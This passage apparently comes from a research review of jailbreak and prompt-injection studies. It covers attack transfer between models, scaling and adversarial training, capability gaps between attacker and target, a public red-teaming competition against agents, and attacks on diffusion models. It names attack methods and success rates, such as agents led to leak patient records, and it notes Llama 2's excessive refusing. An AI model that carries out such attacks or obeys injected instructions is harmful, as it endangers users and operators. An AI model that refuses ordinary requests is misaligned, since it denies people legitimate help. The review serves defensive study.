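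Differences between runs could also help with defense. Chang and colleagues calculated the effect of running two models together and refusing a request whenever either model did. Pairing models from different runs on the same data reduced the share of reliable jailbreaks 1.28 times as much as pairing models from the same run, and both kinds of pair refused almost the same number of harmless requests. The researchers had predicted a factor of 1.5.

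## Twenty open models compared in pairs to find what predicts transfer

Chang and colleagues compared models from a single pretraining project. Models from different companies differ in many more ways, yet some jailbreaks still work on several of them. To find out when, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, ran the same jailbreaks on 20 open models and compared every pair. They concluded that a jailbreak is more likely to transfer if it works strongly on the first model and if the two models represent ordinary text similarly. They published a version of the paper in 2026 as *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*.

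### How the study scored jailbreaks and transfer

The study covered seven Llama, seven Gemma and six Qwen models, ranging from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered 10,329 prompts ten times. The prompts came from StrongREJECT, which applies 33 jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests. GPT-4o-mini scored the roughly two million replies from 0 to 1 using the StrongREJECT rubric.

Each prompt got two scores on each model. Its strength is the average score of its ten replies, and its success is the highest of the ten. A prompt that gets nine refusals and one fully harmful answer has a strength of 0.1 and a success of 1. Sampling several replies mattered, since for nearly one prompt in five, scores for replies to the same prompt ranged from 0 to 1. But the success score is fragile, because a single mistaken verdict can turn a failure into a success.

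For each pair of models, the researchers measured how well a prompt's strength on one (the source) predicted its success on the other (the target). They counted a success score of at least 0.5 as a jailbreak and calculated the AUROC, which here is the probability that a prompt that jailbreaks the target was stronger on the source than one that doesn't. They averaged the two directions, so the 380 ordered pairs give 190 distinct results.

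The AUROC depends only on how the prompts rank. If the target answers just 20 of the 10,329 prompts, and these are the 20 strongest on the source, the AUROC is 1, even if hundreds of other strong jailbreaks from the source fail on the target. A high value therefore doesn't mean that an attacker's prompts will usually transfer.

### Measuring whether two models represent text alike

Researchers cannot directly compare the activations of two models, which may differ in number and arrangement. Angell and colleagues instead compared which prompts lie close together inside each model. They took 10,000 harmless instructions from a public set called Alpaca and recorded each model's activations at the last token, four fifths of the way through its layers. For every prompt, they listed the 100 others with the nearest activations. The similarity of two models is

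similarity = links found in both models / links found in at least one

where a link joins a prompt to one of its nearest neighbors. Here is a small example with four prompts and one neighbor each:

| Prompt | Nearest neighbor in model A | Nearest neighbor in model B |
|---|---|---|
| Bake bread | Roast a chicken | Roast a chicken |
| Roast a chicken | Bake bread | Bake bread |
| Sort a list in Python | Solve an equation | Solve an equation |
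| Solve an equation | Sort a list in Python | Bake bread |

The models share three of the five distinct links, so their similarity is 3/5, or 0.6. With 10,000 prompts and 100 neighbors each, two unrelated sets of lists would score about 0.005. Real pairs rarely scored above 0.5, which means they rarely shared more than about 67 of every 100 neighbors.

The researchers chose the layer four fifths of the way through each model because it predicted transfer best. Choosing a layer this way tends to make the relationship look somewhat stronger than it is.

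### What the pairs showed

The more similar two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other. No highly similar pair had a low AUROC for this prediction, but some dissimilar pairs had a high one, so low similarity is a poor reason to expect a jailbreak to fail to transfer.

Angell and colleagues describe this trend from a scatter plot and give no correlation coefficient in their 2025 text. In a recorded talk, Angell (2026) said that similarity "loosely correlates" with transfer. The trend was tighter among models with at least 14 billion weights, but only six of the 20 are that large, which gives just 15 pairs. Three of those six are Llama models with 70 billion weights.

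Similarity may also partly reflect model family. Angell noted that models from the same family were more similar to each other. This is unsurprising, since they often share training data or learn from one another's outputs, and they probably share safety training too. Of the 190 pairs, 57 are within a family and 133 are between families. If jailbreaks transfer well within families for any reason, the plot will show a link between similarity and transfer. The pairs are also not independent, since every model appears in 19 of them.

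Transfer also depended on the type of attack. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* found that jailbreaks that give the model a persona transferred far more often than ones that put the request into a cipher. The researchers suggest that attacks in natural language exploit what the models' representations share, while ciphers depend on the quirks of one model. A simpler possibility is that the second model often cannot read the cipher. In the talk, Angell described a model that misread a request with its vowels removed and gave harmless advice about remote logins.

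### Training one model on another's harmless answers

A correlation between similarity and transfer could have many causes, so Angell and colleagues tried to change the similarity themselves. They used distillation, training student models to imitate a teacher model's answers to 52,000 harmless Alpaca instructions. To keep each student from forgetting how to refuse, they added 5,120 of its own refusals to the training data. The teacher supplied no answers to harmful requests.

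There were three pairs, each from two different families:

| Teacher | Student |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
| Gemma 2 27B | Qwen2.5 14B |

Similarity rose most in the pair with the Gemma teacher, from 0.28 to 0.42, or from about 44 shared neighbors per 100 to about 59. It rose by 0.10 to 0.12 in the other two pairs. The gains may be smaller on other prompts, because the 10,000 prompts used to measure similarity came from the same Alpaca set that the students trained on.

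Transfer from student to teacher also rose in all three pairs. The researchers measured it by averaging the success scores on the teacher of prompts that were strong on the student. Angell called the improvement on the fixed set of jailbreaks "a little bit marginal". The improvement was larger for suffixes optimized on the student, with a relative gain of roughly 50% or more for the bigger models.

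The 2025 version says the added similarity "causally improves" transfer, while the abstract of the 2026 version says distillation "systematically increases" it. The experiment shows that distillation changed transfer, but the newer wording is safer because distillation may have worked in some way other than through similarity.

One such way is to make the student harder to jailbreak. The teacher's weights never change, so the average on the fixed set can rise only because a different selection of prompts counts as strong on the student. Suppose 100 prompts are strong on the student and 40 of them work on the teacher, for a transfer rate of 40%. If training teaches the student to resist 30 of the 60 prompts that fail on the teacher, 70 strong prompts remain and the transfer rate rises to 40/70, or 57%.

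Something like this happened with a persona jailbreak. Qwen2.5 7B was highly vulnerable to it, while its teacher, Llama 3.1 8B, mostly refused, and distillation made Qwen much safer against it. Angell found it striking that this safety had apparently carried over without any harmful examples from the teacher. Someone in the audience asked whether any further training would have had the same effect, and Angell said there was not enough evidence to tell. A useful control would be to train the same student on its own harmless answers, or on those of a third model.

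Selection of this kind cannot fully explain the results for optimized suffixes, because the researchers made new suffixes after the distillation. Those results are stronger evidence that a distilled student is a useful stand-in for its teacher, though they come from only three pairs and one type of attack.

### Predicting a model's weakness from its replies

Activations are available only for open models. In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) instead compared models by their replies, which also works for commercial systems. They collected replies from 82 models by 24 developers and used 79 of the models to predict each model's overall attack success rate. They did not try to predict which prompts would transfer.

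Their method converts each reply into a list of numbers that reflects its content and averages these lists for each prompt. The distance between models i and j is

D = (1/√m) × ‖μᵢ − μⱼ‖

where m is the number of prompts and μ holds a model's average lists for all of them. Models that give similar replies end up close together on a map with eight dimensions. To assess a new model, one sends it a few prompts, finds its place on the map, and looks up the known success rates of the models nearby.

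The researchers also combined the map with direct testing, which worked at least as well as either method alone:

predicted ASR = α × (share of test prompts that succeeded) + (1 − α) × (prediction from the map)

The best value of α averaged 0.17 with one test prompt and 0.84 with 50. Suppose the map predicts that a new model will answer 30% of harmful prompts. If the model answers the one prompt it receives, the combined prediction is 0.17 × 100% + 0.83 × 30%, or about 42%. If it answers 20 of 50, the combined prediction is 0.84 × 40% + 0.16 × 30%, or about 38%.

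Helm and colleagues tested how well the combined method identified the most vulnerable quarter of models. Their score, the area under the precision-recall curve, is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.25 for guessing. The method scored 0.84 with 10 prompts and 0.94 with 50, compared with 2,622 prompts for the full test. The map contributed little to the 0.94, since with 50 prompts it reduced the average error by only 0.3 percentage points compared with counting successes alone. It helped more with five prompts, reducing the error by 5.2 points.

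These figures come from a judge that searches for refusal phrases, a method that can badly overstate success rates. A language model judge gave lower rates but ranked the models similarly (the two judges' rates had a correlation of 0.86), so the ranking is more trustworthy than the rates.

Replies to harmless prompts predicted vulnerability about as well as replies to a typical category of harmful prompts. This fits Angell and colleagues' finding that similarity on ordinary text is informative. The result may also reflect a writing style and safety policy shared by models from the same developer. But once the combined method had five test prompts, it beat a prediction based on the developer's other models, so the developer's identity doesn't explain everything.

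The same study shows how much behavior can vary between models with the same architecture, pretraining and weights. Helm and colleagues tested 100 versions of Gemma 3 4B that differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. The attack success rate ranged from 22% to 80%.

### Prompts that force very long outputs

*ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that a shared family can matter less for transfer than shared fine-tuning. The researchers studied prompts that make a model write far more than it should, which ties up the computers that run it. These prompts ask for nothing harmful, so they are not jailbreaks, but the researchers tested transfer the same way, by sending them unchanged to other models.

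They made the prompts for a Llama model with 8 billion weights that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on outputs of its reasoning model R1. They then tried them on three groups of models, stopping every reply at 4,096 tokens:

| Models tested | Typical length of replies |
|---|---|
| Other Llama models | Under 800 tokens |
| R1 and Qwen models fine-tuned on its outputs | Often the full 4,096 tokens |
| Unrelated models, including Gemini 2.0 and Mistral Nemo | Mostly under 800 tokens |

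Li, Wang and colleagues conclude that the weakness probably comes from the fine-tuning data and is not inherent in the Llama design. The failure on four other Llama models supports the claim about the design, but all four have at least 70 billion weights, so the researchers changed the size as well as the fine-tuning.

The apparent success on the R1 group is harder to interpret. R1 and the models trained on its outputs write long chains of reasoning before they answer, and the transfer test includes no ordinary prompts for comparison. If these models often write thousands of tokens anyway, some of the long replies may have had nothing to do with the attack. Sending the same models ordinary prompts of the same length would show how often they write long replies without it.

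### What "similar" has to mean

In these studies, two models can be similar in their activations on harmless text, their replies, their fine-tuning data or the model they descend from, and a pair that is similar in one of these respects may differ in another. A listener at Angell's talk said that a Llama model would probably represent harmless prompts almost identically before and after its refusal training, yet refuse very differently. Angell accepted that such counterexamples were possible, but argued that harmless prompts are a harder test, so finding any correlation with them is more impressive.

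Chang and colleagues' results come close to testing this objection. In their models, shared safety training mattered more than shared pretrained weights, which a comparison on harmless text could easily miss. On the HarmBench templates alone, however, shared pretrained weights mattered more. The StrongREJECT set also relies heavily on templates, which may be why similarity on harmless text predicted transfer as well as it did.

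Shared descent can help predict whether an individual jailbreak prompt will transfer. *One Leak Away* (2025) used the activations of Llama 2 7B Chat to predict which jailbreaks would work on a fine-tuned version that the predictor had not seen. Predictions from the middle or later layers were right about 75% of the time or more. This works because the fine-tuned version inherits most of its parent's weights, so the result is not evidence that a Llama model's activations would predict failures in an unrelated model.

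Transfer also depends on the kind of attack. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) compares attacks on a model's input with attacks that directly alter its internal representations. The internal attacks jailbroke the language models they were made for but did not transfer to others. In models that also accept images, internal attacks could transfer if the models' representations were closely enough aligned. Text prompts don't need such close alignment, because every language model receives the same words. This helps explain why persona prompts can transfer between models with low similarity, while computed suffixes, which Ball and colleagues link to a model's internal refusal direction, transfer less reliably.

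### Whether three families can represent architectures

Angell and colleagues suggest that models develop similar representations "across architectures and training regimes" and that transferable jailbreaks exploit this similarity. They also argue that jailbreaks reveal a deeper flaw than the failure of safety training to generalize. Their experiments cannot support the claim about architectures, because all 20 models are transformers that write text from left to right and pass each token through all of their weights. The researchers list other designs as untested.

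The three families differ in layer sizes, vocabularies and other design details, but also in pretraining text, safety data and developer. All of these change together from one family to the next, so if a jailbreak works on Llama and fails on Qwen, any of these differences could be responsible. Adding more pairs of models from the same families would not solve this problem. Measuring how much architecture contributes would require models with different architectures trained on the same text and safety examples.

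## Whether larger and more capable models resist better

Angell and colleagues compared models of very different sizes, but they studied whether attacks transfer between models, not which sizes are hardest to break. A larger model may be better at recognizing what a user wants, which should help it refuse. It can also read more ciphers, languages and metaphors, which gives an attacker more ways to disguise a request. The effect of size is hard to isolate because developers often change the safety training and filters when they release a larger model.

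### Size within one model family

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues avoided most of this problem in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) by testing Pythia, a family of ten models that share a design and pretraining text. The Pythia models had 7.6 million to 11.6 billion weights as tested. They also tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights.

They turned the models into classifiers for up to six tasks, such as recognizing spam, telling whether a film review is positive, and deciding which of two words is longer. An attack succeeded if the model misclassified an example it had previously classified correctly, so these tests needed no judge. All three attacks added tokens to the end of the text. One was GCG, another (BEAST) built a suffix token by token without gradients, and the third tried random tokens until the attack succeeded.

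Size alone had an inconsistent effect. On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, however, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion weights was easier to fool than one with 124 million, and size made no difference on word length. Larger Qwen2.5 models resisted somewhat better on film reviews but not on spam.

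Howe and colleagues also ran GCG on the chat versions of Qwen2.5, using harmful requests from StrongREJECT. Every increase in size made these models more robust. They think this is because the chat models had already been through safety training, and larger models learn more from it. That is plausible, but Qwen's developers disclose little about how they trained the models, and they may have trained different sizes differently.

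### Training against attacks, and what it costs

The same study tested adversarial training, in which a model is trained on attacked examples labeled with the correct answers. In each round, the researchers attacked the current model, added 200 new examples to a pool, and trained it on a mixture of attacked and ordinary text. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. More rounds brought it below 5% at every model size.

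Larger models needed fewer rounds of training to reach a given level of robustness, but each round took so much more computation that the total was higher. They also kept most of their protection when the researchers moved the adversarial tokens from the end of the prompt to a point 90% of the way through, while small models kept less. The training did not reliably protect models of any size when the tokens came at the beginning.

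To compare the costs of attack and defense, Howe and colleagues measured how much computation an attacker needs to keep a 2% success rate on the spam task as the defender trains for longer. On logarithmic axes, the points lie near a straight line, which corresponds to

A = c · Dˢ

where A is the attacker's computation, D is the computation spent on adversarial training, and c and s are constants for each model. The slope s was below 1 for every size. If s were 0.5, for example, a defender who doubled D would force the attacker to spend only 1.41 times as much. The attacker therefore has the advantage at any fixed size.

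The curves did shift in the defender's favor as the models grew. Howe and colleagues conclude that defense could eventually require less compute than attack if this trend continues, but their largest model had under 12 billion weights, and classifying spam is very different from refusing harmful requests.

### Size in tests of chat models

Comparisons of finished chat models give mixed results. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) ran five families of attack on seven models with 3 to 14 billion weights and found that size did not predict robustness. The models' ranking also depended on how the researchers measured success.

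Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, report a difference between size groups. They tested eight open-weight models on 264 requests, both plain and under eleven attacks. The share of unsafe replies rose from 11.1% to 18.7%, an average increase of 7.6 percentage points. For the three models with at most 31 billion weights, the increase was about 21 points. If the overall average weights the eight models equally, the other five must average

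(8 × 7.57 − 3 × 21) / 5 ≈ −0.5

points, or no increase at all. Three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than to plain requests. Maple and colleagues warn that these models may have failed to understand the disguised requests, or may have refused anything that looked like a jailbreak. They call the size difference tentative, and with only eight models, differences in safety training could easily account for it.

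*aiXamine* (2026) found little difference between two sizes of Qwen3.5. On its scale, where 100 means that a model resisted every attack, the version with 27 billion weights scored 99.5 and the version with 122 billion scored 99.2. Gemini 3, a flagship commercial model from Google, scored about 95 on each of two sets of fixed attacks but only 20 on PAIR, which adapts its attacks to the target. The smaller Qwen model scored 99 on PAIR.

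### The capability gap between attacker and target

PAIR uses one language model to attack another, so its success may depend on the attacker's ability as well as the target's. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested this with more than 600 pairs of attacker and target. The attackers were 22 open models, which the researchers had fine-tuned to stop refusing. The 29 targets included closed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

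Each attacker used up to four methods: PAIR; TAP, a tree search that develops several rewrites at once and drops the weakest; one-shot persuasion; and Crescendo, which works up to the request over several turns. The researchers allowed up to 25 tries at each of 50 HarmBench requests and counted the best method for each pair of attacker and target.

They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, and defined the gap as

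δ = logit(a) − logit(t), where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p))

and a and t are the attacker's and target's scores. The logit stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so a rise from 90% to 95% counts about as much as one from 50% to 68%. The median line through their results is

logit(ASR) = 1.73 · δ − 0.79

Suppose the attacker scores 60% and the target 80%. Their logits are 0.405 and 1.386, so the gap is −0.98. The line gives logit(ASR) = 1.73 × (−0.98) − 0.79 = −2.49, and converting back gives an ASR of 1/(1 + e^2.49), or about 8%. The same calculation gives these predictions for other pairs:

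| Attacker's score (%) | Target's score (%) | Gap | Predicted ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 80 | −0.98 | 8 |
| 80 | 80 | 0 | 31 |
| 80 | 60 | 0.98 | 71 |
| 89.8 | 80 | 0.79 | 64 |
| 89.8 | 95 | −0.77 | 11 |

A deployed model can thus become less safe without changing. If its score stays at 80% while the best freely available attacker's score rises from 60% to 80%, the predicted attack success rate rises from 8% to 31%. Panfilov and colleagues therefore recommend retesting existing systems whenever a much stronger open model comes out.

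The researchers give the human tester in the last two rows a score of 89.8%. They predict that people will find it harder to jailbreak models by hand as the models surpass them in capability. This prediction is the most speculative part of the work, because a person's exam score may have little to do with skill at jailbreaking, and people learn from each success and can use AI tools. It also assumes that attack methods stay the same, although the researchers found that stronger methods work across a wider capability gap.

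Panfilov and colleagues fitted a separate line for each target, so only the attacker varies along each line. The slope is good evidence about attackers, but it is no evidence that making a target more capable would protect it. They also compared different targets. Attacks succeeded less often as the target's score rose (R² = 0.83, leaving out four models), and a curve fitted to Qwen2.5 models closely matched the results for newer closed models. But more capable targets have usually also had more recent safety training, and the comparison cannot separate the effect of capability from that of training.

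The four models left out, Llama 2 in three sizes and Llama 3 8B, were much harder to break than their scores implied, even for far more capable attackers. Llama 2 is known for refusing too much, and Llama 3 8B appears to have had adversarial training. Later Llama models followed the general trend, so the unusual resistance probably came from how Meta trained those four for safety.

### A public competition against AI agents

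*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a much larger test with human attackers, held in March and April 2025. The security company Gray Swan AI ran it with the UK AI Security Institute and offered $171,800 in prizes. Almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models, which acted as agents with simulated tools in 44 scenarios. In one scenario, they tried to make a model acting as a medical clerk reveal another patient's records. Most of the attacks were prompt injections, so the test covered more than whether models refuse harmful requests.

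Participants made about 1.8 million attempts. About 62,000 (3.4%) succeeded, and every model eventually failed in every scenario. The average success rate per session was higher, at 12.7%, probably because a session could include several attempts. Attacks typed into the chat worked in 5.7% of sessions, while those hidden in material the agent would read, such as a web page or an email, worked in 27.1%.

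The organizers chose 4,700 of the successful attacks for a benchmark and ran them on 19 models. The models broke the rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios with one attack per scenario, and most came close to 100% with ten. The benchmark favors the attacker because it contains only prompts that had already worked, some of them written for the model being tested. But Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini had not been in the competition, so the attacks that worked on them had transferred from other models.

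Attacks that worked on robust models tended to work on weaker ones too, which agrees with the asymmetry Lochab and colleagues found between Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. Models from the same company often had similar weaknesses. One short template, with only the harmful task replaced, succeeded in 58% of scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Llama 3.3 70B.

More capable models were slightly more robust on average, but individual models often did not fit this trend. The organizers measured capability with GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini were about equally capable but differed substantially in robustness. GPT-4.5 was roughly ten times the size of GPT-4o but was not correspondingly harder to attack. More reasoning time made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly more robust and had almost no effect on o3-mini.

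The weaker link in the competition doesn't necessarily contradict Panfilov and colleagues' results. Their models ranged from a Llama with one billion weights to OpenAI's o3, while the competition used only leading models. A trend across a wide range can disappear within a narrow part of it. For someone choosing between two leading models, the competition is the more relevant evidence.

### Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1

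In June 2026, a researcher at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence published a test of two much newer Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. A revised version, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), adds Fable 5.1. It uses 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, with four families of attack: TAP, PAIR, one-shot persuasion, and fixed disguises such as encodings and role-play. Open models without safety training wrote the adaptive and persuasive prompts.

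During each attack, an automated scorer flagged possible successes, and a panel of judge models then checked them. The first version had three judges, but one of them confirmed at least 99% of what it saw and so had little effect. Franco replaced them with five models from different companies and counted a success only if at least four agreed. The results, in percent, were:

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
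|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 8.52 | 5.02 | 8.75 |
| PAIR (only some of the requests) | 7.66 | 4.70 | – |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.00 | 0.42 | 7.63 |
| Fixed disguises | 0.17 | 0.04 | – |
| TAP and persuasion combined | 5.76 | 2.72 | 8.19 |

Each TAP percentage is the share of requests for which the search as a whole succeeded. Most successes came within the first one or two steps, so a longer search would probably add little. Fixed disguises almost never worked in about 47,000 attempts on each of two models. This fits with Timm and colleagues, who found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 without adaptive attacks.

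The newest model was the weakest in the combined test. It did worst on psychological manipulation, where 45.6% of attempts succeeded. Opus 4.8 did worst on phishing and ransomware (26.7%), and Fable 5 on misinformation (21.7%). Fable 5.1 improved on its predecessor in at least one area, child safety, where TAP's success rate fell from 10.2% to 5.5%.

Part of Fable 5's advantage came from not answering. It replied to 56% of the prompts, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8 and 76% for Fable 5.1. Among answered prompts, TAP succeeded 9.7% of the time on Fable 5, 10.1% on Opus 4.8 and 12.1% on Fable 5.1. Franco concludes that the models resist tree search about equally well when they reply. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because each model answered a different selection of prompts, and Fable 5 may have left the most dangerous ones unanswered. For a user, an empty reply is also a successful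 defense. The models still differed on persuasion after this adjustment, with success rates of 0.7% for Fable 5, 3.1% for Opus 4.8 and 9.5% for Fable 5.1.

The comparison with Fable 5.1 has a more serious flaw. Franco attacked it with Qwen3.8-27B, a newer model than the Qwen3-32B used on the other two. Panfilov and colleagues' reasoning implies that a more capable attacker would raise the success rate even if the target were equally safe. Franco replies that a better attacker should have helped all the attacks about equally, whereas persuasion improved far more than tree search. But attackers may improve unevenly. Panfilov and colleagues found that an attacker's success correlated most strongly with its scores in social-science subjects, and those skills could matter most in a one-shot attempt at persuasion.

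Anthropic's own tests support the direction of the change but not its size. Its system card, the safety report that accompanies a release, says the new model gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests "somewhat more often than recent Claude models". Running Fable 5 against the newer attacker would show how much of the difference is real.

The judging also leaves some uncertainty, because one judge confirmed 20% of the flagged replies and another confirmed 66.5%. Fable 5 was the most robust model regardless of how many votes Franco required, but Opus 4.8 looked weaker than Fable 5.1 when only one or two were required. Nobody checked a large sample by hand, and the panel never saw successes that the scorer had missed.

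### Other recent tests of leading models

Timm and colleagues also tested older models in July 2026 and found no universal jailbreaks for Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. For the two vulnerable models, they estimated that a random search would cost about $58 per universal jailbreak on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The cost varied more than a hundredfold across all the models. Grok 4.5 was not consistently safer than Grok 4.3. The expert's ten universal jailbreaks for biological threats no longer worked on the newer model, but in every other field it had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more.

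GPT-5.6 Sol was not secure, despite the absence of a universal jailbreak. In *For Research Purpose Only* (2026), four older attacks each scored 0% on 50 AdvBench requests, while a new one scored 38% with one judge and 36% with another. The Wilson interval for 38% runs from about 26% to 52%, so the new attack clearly did better than the older ones. It had worked considerably better on the leading models of May 2026. Some of the older attacks failed because a filter blocked them before they reached the model.

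Resistance to prompt injection has improved too. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a set of unofficial notes on an Anthropic system card, reports that on the benchmark from the 2025 competition, a single attack succeeded about 18% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6, 14% against Sonnet 4.6 and 0.1% against Mythos Preview. Anthropic later reported that Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet on a Gray Swan benchmark. However, the organizers had planned to publish the competition's attacks, so newer models may have learned to resist those specific attacks.

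### Size, safety training and added safeguards

In the scaling experiments, the capability-gap study and the tests of deployed systems, larger or more capable models were often but not always more robust, and attackers did better with more effort. Only the Pythia experiments come close to isolating the effect of size. In those, a model fifty times larger was sometimes easier to fool, while a few rounds of adversarial training helped at every size. The resistance of the early Llama models also suggests that safety training can matter more than capability.

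Adding a filter can change a system's robustness even when the model's weights stay the same. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that, after a jailbreak of Fable 5 led to US export controls, Anthropic added a classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. That figure does not measure how well the filter would stop an attack its developers had not seen.

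VentureBeat reported prompt injection results from the system card for Opus 4.6. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts at the same kind of attack failed, even without safeguards. For the same model, the setting affected the success rate more than the safeguards did.

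Filters may also explain part of Franco's results. In the combined test, attacks on cybersecurity requests succeeded 9.2% of the time on Opus 4.8, 0.3% on Fable 5 and 1.2% on Fable 5.1. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic releases each Fable model alongside a Mythos version with looser safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. The low rates on the Fable models could therefore come from stricter filters, better safety training, or both. Running the same cybersecurity attacks on both versions would show how much the filters contribute, because the underlying model is identical.

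## Diffusion, mixture-of-experts and state-space models

Nearly every model tested so far generates text from left to right and uses attention, which lets a transformer draw on all the earlier text. Among the alternative designs, a diffusion model fills in its reply in any order, a mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only some of its weights, and a state-space model keeps a running summary of the earlier text instead of using attention. Researchers have tried jailbreak prompts on diffusion models several times, but hardly ever on state-space models.

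### How a diffusion model writes a reply

A diffusion language model starts with a fully masked reply whose length is fixed in advance. At each step it predicts all the masked positions at once, keeps the predictions it is most confident about, and predicts the rest again using those words as context. The word "cannot" may therefore appear in the middle of a refusal before the opening words have been filled in.

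During training, the model sees text with a random share of the tokens hidden and learns to reduce

loss = −Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | visible tokens)

where the sum runs over the hidden positions. The visible tokens can lie on either side of a gap, whereas an ordinary model predicts each token only from those before it.

A diffusion model doesn't have to settle its opening words first, which could make refusal stronger or weaker. Attacks that rely on the reply opening with agreement might be somewhat less effective, but a word placed anywhere in the reply can influence every position that is still masked, including earlier ones.

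Most of the tests use the same four open models, each with seven or eight billion weights. LLaDA was trained from scratch as a diffusion model, and LLaDA-1.5 adds preference training. Dream started from the weights of a left-to-right model. MMaDA also handles images.

### Older attacks on four diffusion models

In October 2026, Gan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Responses Are Jailbreak Templates*, reported how attacks designed for ordinary models did on these four. The success rates on HarmBench, in percent, were:

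| Attack | LLaDA | LLaDA-1.5 | Dream | MMaDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 17.7 | 16.7 | 0.0 | 29.0 |
| AutoDAN | 11.5 | 12.5 | 6.5 | 0.8 |
| GCG | 24.3 | 28.3 | 6.7 | 38.5 |
| PAIR | 43.6 | 41.4 | 1.5 | 40.0 |
| ReNeLLM | 34.2 | 38.0 | 6.5 | 2.5 |

Gan and colleagues tested the scenario-based attack ReNeLLM on four diffusion models using JailbreakBench. It succeeded on 78% of requests to LLaDA, 76% to LLaDA-1.5, 74% to Dream and 49% to MMaDA. These results contradict the paper's conclusion that prompts designed for left-to-right models "do not transfer effectively" to diffusion models.

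The figure for Dream is doubtful. *The Devil Behind the Mask* (Wen, Qu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of the same models, reports a success rate of only 11.5% for ReNeLLM on Dream, using the same benchmark but a different judge. Both papers also report GPT-4o's average rating of the replies for harmfulness, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 2.5 for Dream and 4.8 for LLaDA, and Dream's rating fits the lower success rate better. But the papers agree closely on the two LLaDA models (80% and 76% in the earlier one). At least one older attack therefore works well on models that have never generated text from left to right.

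A low rate in the table can also occur because a model has trouble understanding disguised requests, rather than because it resisted the attack. This may be why MMaDA answered more plain requests than disguised ones. On JailbreakBench, it answered 57% of the plain requests but only 49% of those rewritten by ReNeLLM. On HarmBench, its rate fell from 29% for plain requests to 0.8% with AutoDAN.

Apart from a new AutoDAN row and one mismatched number, the HarmBench figures in the 2026 table repeat those that Wen and colleagues had published, so the table is not a second, independent measurement. Wen and colleagues reported a rate of 19.3% for GCG on MMaDA and 38.5% for the same attack and model on JailbreakBench. The 2026 table gives 38.5% as the HarmBench rate, so someone may have copied the wrong number.

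"Unchanged" here describes the attack method, not necessarily the prompts. PAIR rewrites its prompts based on the target's replies, so it may have produced new ones for each diffusion model. If so, its 43.6% result on LLaDA would be evidence of recurrence, not transfer.

The models' design is a poor explanation for the low rates. AutoDAN also failed completely on Llama 2 in one of Nguyen and colleagues' tests, so a rate near zero is not unusual for an ordinary model. Wen and colleagues found comparable resistance when they ran PAIR and an old role-play jailbreak on the four diffusion models and two ordinary ones. Dream, the only one of the four that they describe as built on weights from a left-to-right model, was also the hardest to break with older attacks. If the way a model generates text stopped these attacks, one would expect them to work best on Dream.

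Diffusion models can also be used to attack ordinary models. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) summarizes work by Lüdke and colleagues, who used a diffusion model to write jailbreak prompts. With 2,000 restarts per target, the prompts succeeded on every request to Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Their success rate on ChatGPT-5 was 53% with 100 attempts. These budgets are large, but the prompts were fluent, and writing them required no access to the target's weights.

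### Computed suffixes on LLaDA

Neyroud and Corley (2026), in *GCG Attack on a Diffusion LLM*, made an early attempt to run GCG on LLaDA. They worked mostly with the base version. It gave no harmful reply to 93.65% of the AdvBench requests, and they chose 50 of those requests. They tried a random starting suffix, a suffix first optimized on the ordinary model Qwen, and small changes to the request's wording.

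Both kinds of suffix largely failed, and many of the replies were nonsensical or unrelated to the request. Changing the request itself worked much better, although this can also change its meaning. The attacks were "overwhelmingly unsuccessful" against the instruction-tuned version of LLaDA.

The loss was a poor predictor of whether an attack would succeed. In one set of ten altered requests, the only one that produced a harmful answer had the third-worst loss. An ordinary model can compute the exact probability of a target sentence in one pass, but for LLaDA it has to be estimated by hiding different random parts of the sentence and averaging the results, with 128 samples recommended for each estimate. The estimates were noisy, and they took so much computation that the suffix searches were limited to 60 rounds or fewer, compared with 500 in the original GCG work.

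*Where to Start Alignment?* (2025) also found the original GCG inefficient and unsuitable for models like LLaDA, and redesigned it. Both reports are better evidence that the standard search works poorly on diffusion models than that no effective suffix exists. In tests by Gan and colleagues, however, GCG raised LLaDA's rate on JailbreakBench from 11% to 27%.

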